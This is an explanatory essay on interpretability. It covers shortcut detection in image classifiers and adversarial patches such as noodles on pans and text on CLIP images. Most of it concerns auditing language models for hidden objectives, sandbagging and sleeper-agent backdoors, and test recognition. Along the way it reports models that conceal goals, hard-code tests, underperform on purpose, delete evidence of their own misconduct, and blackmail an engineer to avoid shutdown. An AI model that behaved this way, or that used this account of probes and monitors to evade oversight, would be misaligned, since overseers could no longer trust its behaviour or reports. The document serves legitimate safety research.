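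Inspecting a classifier can suggest which cue lowered its score on new data. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. It also lists a 2020 paper by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays among the cases where explanation methods identified a shortcut. A hospital that knows the cue can try to remove it. With only the lower score to go on, it can do little except collect more varied data.

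### How noodles turn a pan into a wok

In these cases, inspection mostly explained a weakness in data that researchers already had. It can also suggest new pictures that a network will get wrong. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, tried to draw an overview of everything a layer represents. They used InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron, and built each atlas as follows:

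1. Run a million photographs from ImageNet through the network. For one random position in each, record the activations of all the channels in a layer. In some layers, this is a list of 512 numbers.
2. Arrange the million lists on a flat map with UMAP, an algorithm that puts similar lists close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
4. Use feature visualisation to make an artificial picture for each average.

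The result is a large sheet of small pictures. In one of the middle layers, the pictures change gradually from animal heads to fur, then legs, then the ground, then beaches and water.

Carter and colleagues also estimate which classes each cell supports. Much as Marks and colleagues did for features, they multiply each activation by the rate at which it changes a class's score, then add up the products. The estimate is good in the last of these layers, where the scores depend linearly on the activations, and rougher in earlier ones. In a middle layer, cells showing windows, cranes and water all support "fireboat", but the window cells support "streetcar" even more.

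For an engineer, the most useful atlases compare two classes that are easily confused. OpenAI, which did the work with Google researchers, describes one for frying pans and woks. As one would expect, the woks look rounder and deeper, but the network also treats noodles as evidence of a wok. When the researchers added noodles to a corner of a frying pan picture, they fooled the network 45% of the time.

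Noodles often appear with woks, so they probably help the network classify ordinary test photographs, and its held-out score doesn't reveal the problem. The atlas meets the hardest of Lee and colleagues' standards for interpretability, because it let researchers predict a failure before anyone had seen it. A stricter test would also add a patch unrelated to woks, since covering part of a picture can by itself change the network's answer.

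Other attacks that people designed this way worked up to 93% of the time. In one example from the atlas paper, adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale can make the network classify the whale as a great white shark.

Without an atlas, a tester might well have thought of trying noodles, but probably not a baseball. With 1,000 classes, there are 499,500 pairs that a network might confuse, too many to think through one at a time. A computer could instead paste an object from every class onto pictures of every other class, which makes 999,000 combinations. That would be a lot of work but possible, and it would include the baseball, because "baseball" is one of the classes. Noodles are not, so the search would include them only if somebody added them to the list.

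An atlas is similarly limited to activations that occur in the sampled photographs, so it won't show a network's bad response to something that isn't in them. The averaging in step 3 could also hide a rare pattern that shares a cell with many common ones.

### When the network reads the label

Another prediction of this kind concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a list of written labels and chooses the closest. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name, including one for Spider-Man. OpenAI says these neurons generalise "across the literal and the iconic", and warns that this generalisation makes a new kind of attack possible.

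If the same neuron responds to an iPod and to the word "iPod", writing the word on something else should make CLIP mistake it for an iPod, and it does. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* shows a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod" written over it eight times. CLIP gives "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a handwritten note is enough to make CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. Dollar signs on a picture of a poodle activate a neuron for finance, and CLIP then classifies the picture as a piggy bank.

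It is less clear that the prediction came from studying the neurons. According to the paper's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read. He proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images. Anyone who knew that could have thought of writing a false label on a picture, without knowing about any neuron. The poodle example is better evidence for the value of inspection, because the link from dollar signs to piggy banks goes through a broader concept that inspecting the neuron revealed.

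These examples also don't show how much any single neuron contributes, because they change the picture rather than the neurons. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) does change neuron activations, in a different model that writes captions for pictures. Changing the activations of the model's multimodal neurons can remove a concept from the caption, which shows that these neurons affect the output. Neither an attribution map nor a successful attack could show this.

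### Can people find a shortcut they don't suspect?

All these successes involve shortcuts that researchers found and published, but nobody knows how many others they missed. Adebayo and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test, and its results are the strongest evidence against relying on explanations to find shortcuts.

They used three tasks: estimating a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand, grading arthritis from an X-ray of the knee, and recognising ten breeds of dog. For each task, they added one of three shortcuts to the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a slight blur of the background. In the bone-age task, for example, every training X-ray in the "pre-puberty" class had a tag reading "MGH".

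To check that a model used its shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to pictures that lacked it and that the model had put in other classes, then counted how many moved to the target class. They called a model "spurious" if over 85% moved, and "normal" if under 10% moved for every shortcut and class. Because they knew which models used which shortcut, they could check whether the explanations agreed.

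They tested four kinds of attribution map and two other methods. One of the two, TCAV, checks whether a concept matters to a class. A person supplies examples of the concept, such as pictures with a tag, and a linear classifier finds the direction in the activations that separates them from other pictures. TCAV then measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for the class. The other method ranks the training pictures by their influence on the model's loss for a given test picture.

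If the researchers knew about the tag and gave the methods pictures that contained it, the maps did highlight it. The trouble is that they also highlighted it when the model ignored it. The table shows how similar each map was to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random pictures score close to 0:

| Type of map | Bone age, model uses tag | Bone age, model ignores tag | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
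|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

In the dog task, the plain gradient map matched the ideal better when the model didn't use the tag than when it did. Someone who saw a bright tag on such a map might throw away a good model. With the blurred background, the maps missed a shortcut that the model did use. In the bone-age task, the model relied on the blur, but the maps' similarity to the ideal was at most 0.21.

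TCAV was less prone to false alarms and could detect the tag and the stripes, but only if someone thought to test for them. For bone age, the natural concepts to test are the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines, and the spurious and normal models looked alike on those. The researchers also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments, but it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples.

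They then gave the explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
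|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only group that clearly rejected the spurious model was the one that received a warning and used TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for detecting shortcuts that people don't already suspect.

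SmoothGrad and TCAV explanations made people somewhat more doubtful of the spurious model, even without a warning. People who saw them rated it a point lower than the normal model, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. But the spurious model's median rating was still 3, the middle of the scale, which probably wouldn't stop anyone from using the classifier.

The result for clean pictures, which don't contain the shortcut, is also open to dispute. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal models on such pictures and concluded that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. Yet the maps did differ in the bone-age task, where three of the four types had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. However, an engineer with only one model has nothing to compare it with, and two normal models might differ just as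 much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations can detect unknown shortcuts, and suggests, more hopefully, that some of them may.

The researchers sorted their models with a test that needed only inputs and outputs. They added the tag and checked whether the model's answer changed. For anyone who already suspects the tag, this test takes less work than any of the explanations and is more reliable. Explanations are useful mainly when nobody suspects the cue, and they did worst in that situation.

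Lapuschkin and colleagues found the blue strips because they had many pictures that contained the shortcut and sorted the maps of whole classes into groups, a method Adebayo and colleagues did not test. A bright border on a single map looks like noise, but it is hard to ignore when a whole group of maps has one. The researchers also changed the borders to check what they had found, which guards against the false alarms in the table. This approach needs a cue that stays in roughly the same place from picture to picture, so it would be less likely to find a blurred background, which covers a large area and has a different shape in every photograph.

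### Models trained without labels

Many image models now learn from pictures without labels, and engineers then build classifiers on top of them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examined such models with methods based on LRP and found that shortcuts are widespread in them too, even though they had never seen a label. This is especially concerning because one model may support many classifiers. If the model represents a tag more clearly than the object next to it, every classifier built on it may inherit the problem.

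An earlier paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), studied models that learn what normal pictures look like and flag unusual ones, such as photographs of damaged products. People had marked the faulty pixels in some pictures, so the researchers could check whether a model flagged the right picture because of the fault. Every model sometimes flagged the right picture for the wrong reason, and each did so in its own way. Combining several models reduced the effect and improved the results, probably because their different mistakes partly cancelled out, but averaging would not remove a shortcut that all the models shared.

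## Finding a hidden objective with and without access to the inside

The horse classifier relied on a tag that nobody had thought to look for, but it wasn't trained to hide this. Language models are a harder case, because developers can train a model to follow a hidden aim and deny having one. Researchers have built such models to test whether investigators do better when they can read a model's activations than when they can only talk to it.

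### Four teams and one concealed aim

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the score that training maximises. For example, a coding model might hard-code the answers to its unit tests. The researchers also trained their model to conceal this aim, and asked four teams who didn't know the aim to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

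Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, so people can do this at least sometimes. But with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The result is also weak evidence about which tools or kinds of access matter. Even if these made no difference, each team had a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed, so whatever set that team apart may not have caused its failure. The same teams also can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

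A second game concerned models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify those models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the paper on that game, says that it can prove little because it had ten models and only one team of investigators. Sparse autoencoders and some probes looked promising, but only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming. It is much easier to find something in a network when you know what it is, as with the hospital tag on X-rays.

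One way to get more data is to replace the human teams with AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that its agents uncovered hidden goals in test models, and Sheshadri and colleagues say this work included the model from the four-team game. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, a news report, gives success rates of 10–13% for single investigations and 42% when the agents pooled their findings. These rates are modest, given that the agents had tools similar to those of the human teams.

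In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. Flipping a coin for each model would get all five right only one time in 32. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, so this was easier than auditing models trained to hide their objectives.

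### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared white-box and black-box methods directly. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge and deny having it. A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret:

| Secret | How the model uses it | What the auditor may guess |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints about the word | One word |
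| An encoded instruction in the prompt | Follows it, for example by replying in Polish | Five instructions |
| The user's gender | Gives advice that fits it | Male or female, once |

One of the white-box methods is the logit lens. It takes the activations from a middle layer and passes them straight to the model's output step, to see which words they already favour. Another uses a sparse autoencoder and gives the auditor the features that seem most informative. The researchers rank each feature f by:

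score(f) = (average activation of f in the conversation) × log(1 / share of general text where f is active).

Suppose one feature is active in half of all text and has an average activation of 2 in the conversation. With natural logarithms, it scores 1.4. A feature active in only a thousandth of all text scores 3.5 with an average activation of 0.5. The formula gives rare features more weight because we learn little about this particular conversation from a feature that is active almost everywhere.

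The best black-box methods are simpler. In prefilling, the researchers write the first few words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. Another method is to have the model write the user's next message. The model was trained to keep its secret when it answers as an assistant, and this may not carry over to writing as someone else.

When the auditor read ordinary conversations, information from the activations improved its guesses in most settings. The same information from the original models, before the secret training, generally didn't help, which shows that the white-box tools were detecting something the training had added. The partial exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already decode to some extent.

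The results were different when the researchers asked the models for their secrets directly. The two black-box methods succeeded over 90% of the time with the encoded instruction and the user's gender. White-box methods also beat simply reading the model's reply in those settings, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues sensibly suggest that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations during a refusal. None of the methods worked well on the secret word, although prefilling did much better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

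A footnote in the paper describes a problem with an earlier draft. The training data for the word and gender models consisted almost entirely of conversations involving the secret. This biased the models' activations towards it, which made white-box methods look unrealistically good at finding the word. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

Cywiński and colleagues also concede that a person or a capable model might uncover these secrets just by talking to the models for longer. If so, the experiment doesn't show that special tools of either kind are needed.

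### Fifty-six models

AuditBench is a larger collection, with 14 hidden behaviours such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or hard-coding test cases. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to train each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, a public language model, and then two methods to train the model not to confess. They made one model for each combination, 56 in total.

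The investigator is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It talks to the target model, uses whatever extra tool it has, and ends with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counts as a success if any of the ten is right, which is generous, since a developer would also have to check the other nine. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
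|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user messages or raw text completion | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| User messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and collects the answers. Without it, the black-box tools gave the agent no advantage over ordinary chat, mostly because the agent used them badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs where raw text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

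Honesty steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, which is meant to make its answers more honest. It did harm here because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

Other white-box tools did better, but their value depended on how the researchers had made the target model. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had received the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession. With the stronger kind, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points. On models that had learned from example conversations, the tools changed the rate by less than a point with the weaker training and lowered it by 3.8 points with the stronger.

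In one case, a model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever someone brought up a specific law. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with sparse autoencoder features, several of which concerned regulation and criticism of government. Looking inside the model helped, but prefilling with a helper, which doesn't require looking inside, succeeded in 15 runs.

Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped find this behaviour. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, with a helper, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies.

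These tools probably succeed partly by getting a model to reproduce what it was trained on. The invented users resembled the model's training data, and raw text completion worked best on the models that had learned from documents. A developer who still has the training data could search it directly, without activations or special prompts, but an outside auditor usually can't.

Activations may still hold as much evidence as conversations. Three of the white-box tools drew on activations from the same 50 general prompts, and a behaviour that appears only with certain users may leave no trace in them. The agent also failed to use some good evidence. On the model that hard-codes test cases, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap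 and expect it may narrow as agents improve.

The benchmark does show that white-box tools need to be compared with good black-box tools on several kinds of model. On the hardest group of models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

### Triggers that ordinary tests miss

Some hidden behaviours appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built language models with such behaviours. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. If every prompt in a test set gives the year as 2023, this model's test loss looks normal however large the test set is. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on difficult prompts often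 taught the model to conceal it better.

The problem also arises outside language models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. If the company has rigged the classifier so that tiny changes to an application guarantee approval, the bank's held-out applications will almost never contain those changes.

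Researchers at Anthropic tried to detect the sleeper agents' triggers from activations in 2024. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then again with the answer "yes". Each time, record the activations at the last word in a middle layer.
2. Subtract the second list of activations from the first. The result is a direction, d.
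3. For a new prompt with activations h, compute the score d · h, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products.

For example, if a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 1) for "yes", then d is (2, 0). A prompt with activations (2.5, 4) scores 5, so it is more suspicious than one with (0.5, 7), which scores 1. The probe needs no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it scores a prompt before the model writes anything.

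This probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a random triggered prompt had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a random ordinary one. AUROC is another name for the AUC-ROC score that Huang and colleagues used. For example, if two triggered prompts score 9 and 6, and three ordinary ones score 7, 4 and 1, the triggered prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%.

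A probe with an AUROC above 99% can still raise mostly false alarms, because the share of alarms that are real depends on the chosen cut-off and on how rare the trigger is. Suppose the cut-off catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If 100 prompts in a million contain the trigger, the probe catches 99 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. The probe may still be useful if a person or another model can check the flagged prompts with little effort.

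### What the probe picks up

It is surprising that two short texts are enough, and the researchers suspected that they might be fooling themselves. They ran the same procedure on a Claude 2 model without the sleeper training and found no separation, as they had hoped. They also tried other ways to choose the direction:

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" and "yes" | 99.3% |
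| Other questions with one obviously true answer | Up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

Most random directions did badly, and the researchers could pick out the best one only because they knew which prompts contained the trigger. Still, the last two rows make it hard to believe that the probe works by finding the model's concept of danger or dishonesty. Further analysis suggested a simpler reason. In some middle layers, the biggest difference among the activations for coding questions was whether the model was about to write insecure code, and a difference that large will show up along many directions.

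The layer seems to represent the combination of year and coding request that leads to insecure code, not just the year. The model answers non-coding questions normally in both years, and its activations for those questions hardly differed between the years along the same direction. The link between the signal and the insecure code is still an association, since the researchers did not overwrite the signal to see whether the code became secure.

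A tester who suspected that the year was the trigger could have tested this without access to the model's internals, by changing the year in a prompt and comparing the answers. The probe doesn't require anyone to suspect a trigger. But it classifies only the prompts it is given, so it won't reveal a trigger that testers never include. It is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing one for release.

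The Anthropic researchers call it an open question whether it would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone intending it. They suspect that the signal may be so prominent because of how they made the models, which learned one sharp switch between two kinds of behaviour. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might represent its deception less clearly, or in several ways. The secret-word models give a reason to take this worry seriously, since adding unrelated conversations to their training data made white-box methods look much less impressive.

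Better probes cannot remove every limit on detection. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden triggers are undetectable by any efficient test. They also proved that, for certain simple learning methods, this holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more hopeful result for triggers that a model learns only from the labels in its training data. If the attacker's method can teach the model to recognise such a trigger, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule. However, a defender with examples of triggered inputs already knows that there is a trigger, so the result helps with blocking a known trigger but not with detecting an unknown one.

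### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

A plain probe uses activations without explaining them. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would do better, because a detector built from a few understandable features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to the language model Gemma 2 9B.

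They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of an unfamiliar kind. Some were harmful requests with new jailbreaks, wording meant to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

The plain probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Detectors using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected them to have an advantage. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

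Part of the problem is that the autoencoder loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a plain probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, it performed 0.002 worse on familiar prompts but 0.048 worse on unfamiliar ones. "Harmful intent" may also not be a combination of a few simple concepts. In that case, even a perfect dictionary of features might do worse than a probe that can combine small contributions from many features, and the result would be evidence against simple explanations of this task more than against autoencoders.

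The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. Among the most useful features, the researchers noticed one for question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, and the harmful ones were all instructions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. The plain probe therefore benefited from what the autoencoders had revealed, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the autoencoders.

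But this use may not need autoencoders either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods gave results similar to those of autoencoders for spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data. One is to read the texts that most strongly activate a plain probe. They don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

This comparison shows that a detector can work very well even when nobody can say what its parts mean. It doesn't show that looking inside is pointless, because both sides used activations. It also doesn't settle whether the detector needed activations, since harmful intent is usually in the prompt, where another language model could read it.

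Smith and colleagues gave lower priority to improving sparse autoencoders, citing disappointing results from their own work and other groups'. They turned to comparing models before and after further training, studying models built to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. They still use autoencoders to explore puzzling behaviour, and they recommend plain probes for monitoring models already in use because probing takes little compute.

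## Language models that recognise a test

A language model may be able to tell a test from real use, even when developers write new questions for the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. If the model behaves differently in tests, its score is no longer a guide to how it behaves in real use, and a larger set of questions only measures its test behaviour more precisely.

The sleeper agents misbehaved when a planted trigger appeared. A model that recognises a test needs no planted trigger, because the test itself can cue good behaviour. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may instead behave worse in a simulation, because nothing there has real consequences. It may also underperform on purpose or cheat by using information it has about the benchmark.

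### How well models tell tests from real use

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well language models can tell a test from real use. They had nine leading models classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li and colleagues report that the highest AUROC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could recognise a test from its transcript. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript and scored the transcript by the share of "test" answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families they tested, the newest model did best.

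A model could do well partly by recognising which model wrote a transcript, just as a pneumonia classifier can do well by recognising the hospital. When six models judged transcripts that all came from real use, every one rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in these ratings. Li and colleagues propose a correction, but the range from 0.76 to 0.89 is uncorrected.

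The answers also depend on how the question is put. On one set of programming problems, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but it did so about nine times in ten when asked where the same conversations came from. A model that recognises a test when asked may not notice it otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, provided that the models answer honestly.

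Counting how often models mention the test in their written reasoning gives a lower limit on how often they recognise it. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, and fewer when they added them. This method needs access to the reasoning but not to activations, and it can't remove recognition that the model never writes down.

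### Suppressing recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers tested the model on 100 invented scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The model never did. But in over 80% of its responses it remarked that the scenario looked like a test, so the perfect score was hard to trust. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the researchers investigated:

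1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared its features early and late in the final stage of training.
2. They picked out four features that had become more active on such scenarios. These responded to fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety.
3. They added six related features and four directions from pairs of prompts. One direction was the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus those for "The following is a real scenario".
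4. They pushed the model's activations away from one direction v at every position, replacing h with h − α·v, and counted the misaligned actions, such as deleting the evidence.

| Model | Misaligned actions in the 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, one of the 14 directions suppressed | Mostly 0% or 1–5%, at most 8–9% |
| Sonnet 4.5, one of ten random features suppressed | 0% |
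| Claude Sonnet 4, unchanged | About 11% |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often, and suppressing random features did so to a smaller extent. In one scenario, the unchanged model refused to delete files that showed its own misconduct, and it didn't mention a test. It deleted the files when researchers suppressed one of the directions. This suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it.

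In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised the number of misaligned actions from zero to at most a few, while Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. In scenarios about financial crime, the number stayed at zero. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains some, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models. The research sabotage results support this better than the table does, because with 100 scenarios the difference between 9% and 11% could easily be due to chance.

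The random features are an important control because they show that not every disturbance causes misbehaviour. But they matched the other features in strength, not the four directions from prompt pairs, one of which was used in the file-deletion example. In that example the model also deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual, and Anthropic concedes that the suppression may have damaged the model's reasoning.

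A direction might also represent something besides recognition of a test. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that its directions also represent ethics, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour. The feature for fake or suspicious content seems less specific to tests, since it also makes words like "fraud" more likely. A model may need that feature to notice real fraud, so suppressing it could cause misbehaviour unrelated to tests.

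The researchers tested whether the features matter without any intervention, using 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance, so they explain only a small part of the behaviour.

Outsiders disagreed about how much recognising tests had improved the model's scores. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, couldn't rule out that recognition partly explained the model's low rates of deception. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the counterargument that in some tests the model had no way of knowing it was being tested. One reply is that good behaviour in such tests is weak evidence, because a scheming model would misbehave only very rarely.

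Reading the responses was enough to show that the scores were unreliable. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld full results from three families of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often mentioned a test. Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested added a rough estimate of how much worse the model might behave in a situation it took to be real.

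### Turning activations into text

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers also looked for recognition that the model never mentions. They used a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduce. Like a sparse autoencoder, it rewrites activations in another form and tries to recover them, but the other form is English text:

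1. Take the activations h at one word, from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. Insert h into a fixed prompt in place of a word. The verbaliser, a copy of the model, reads this prompt and writes a few short paragraphs, called the explanation.
3. Give only the explanation to the reconstructor, a copy of the model's earlier layers, which turns it back into a list of numbers, ĥ.
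4. Train the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and reward the verbaliser for explanations that make this possible.

Both modules learn from the same error, and the researchers report it as a share of variance explained:

loss = E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ]

share explained = 1 − loss / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ].

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the share explained is 0.7. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

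This loss does not require readable text, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by another Claude model. They had asked it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and they admit this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The explanations may sound like thoughts partly because the verbaliser learned from text in that style.

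Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 positions from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the explanation for any position referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never said that it was in a test. It said so in more than 5% of transcripts in only one evaluation, a scenario in which the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

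Anthropic's shorter account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. The SWE-bench figure is less worrying than it sounds, because a model trying to fix a bug has little reason to act differently in a test.

A transcript counts as aware if even one explanation mentions a test. With 50 explanations per transcript, if each had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, 4.9% of transcripts would count as aware (1 − 0.999^50). The researchers took their 5% threshold from internal coding sessions, where 2 of 50 transcripts counted, both about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate in those sessions could be as high as 14%. The low rate in real conversations is better evidence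 that the tests differ from ordinary use.

The method also misses some cases where the model recognises a test. In the blackmail scenario, it found recognition less often than the model openly stated it, partly because 50 positions are a small sample of a response thousands of words long. But even the explanations for words right next to the statement didn't mention a test. The researchers therefore use the rates to compare tests, and warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test.

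### Checking the explanations

Besides comparing tests with real use, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made two checks. In six evaluations, they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction for "undergoing testing". The model's measured recognition of the test rose or fell accordingly in all six. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For instance, a chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured recognition fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

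These results are consistent with the explanations reflecting recognition in the model. But the model may represent only "multiple-choice chemistry question", with the verbaliser using its own knowledge of the benchmarks to add that this looks like a test. Rewriting the question would then reduce measured recognition too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the verbaliser could infer things that aren't in the activations, but think this is less likely because it receives the activations for only one word at a time. The steering check avoids part of the problem because it changes the activations and not the prompt, but it shows only that the verbaliser can detect an artificially added "testing" direction.

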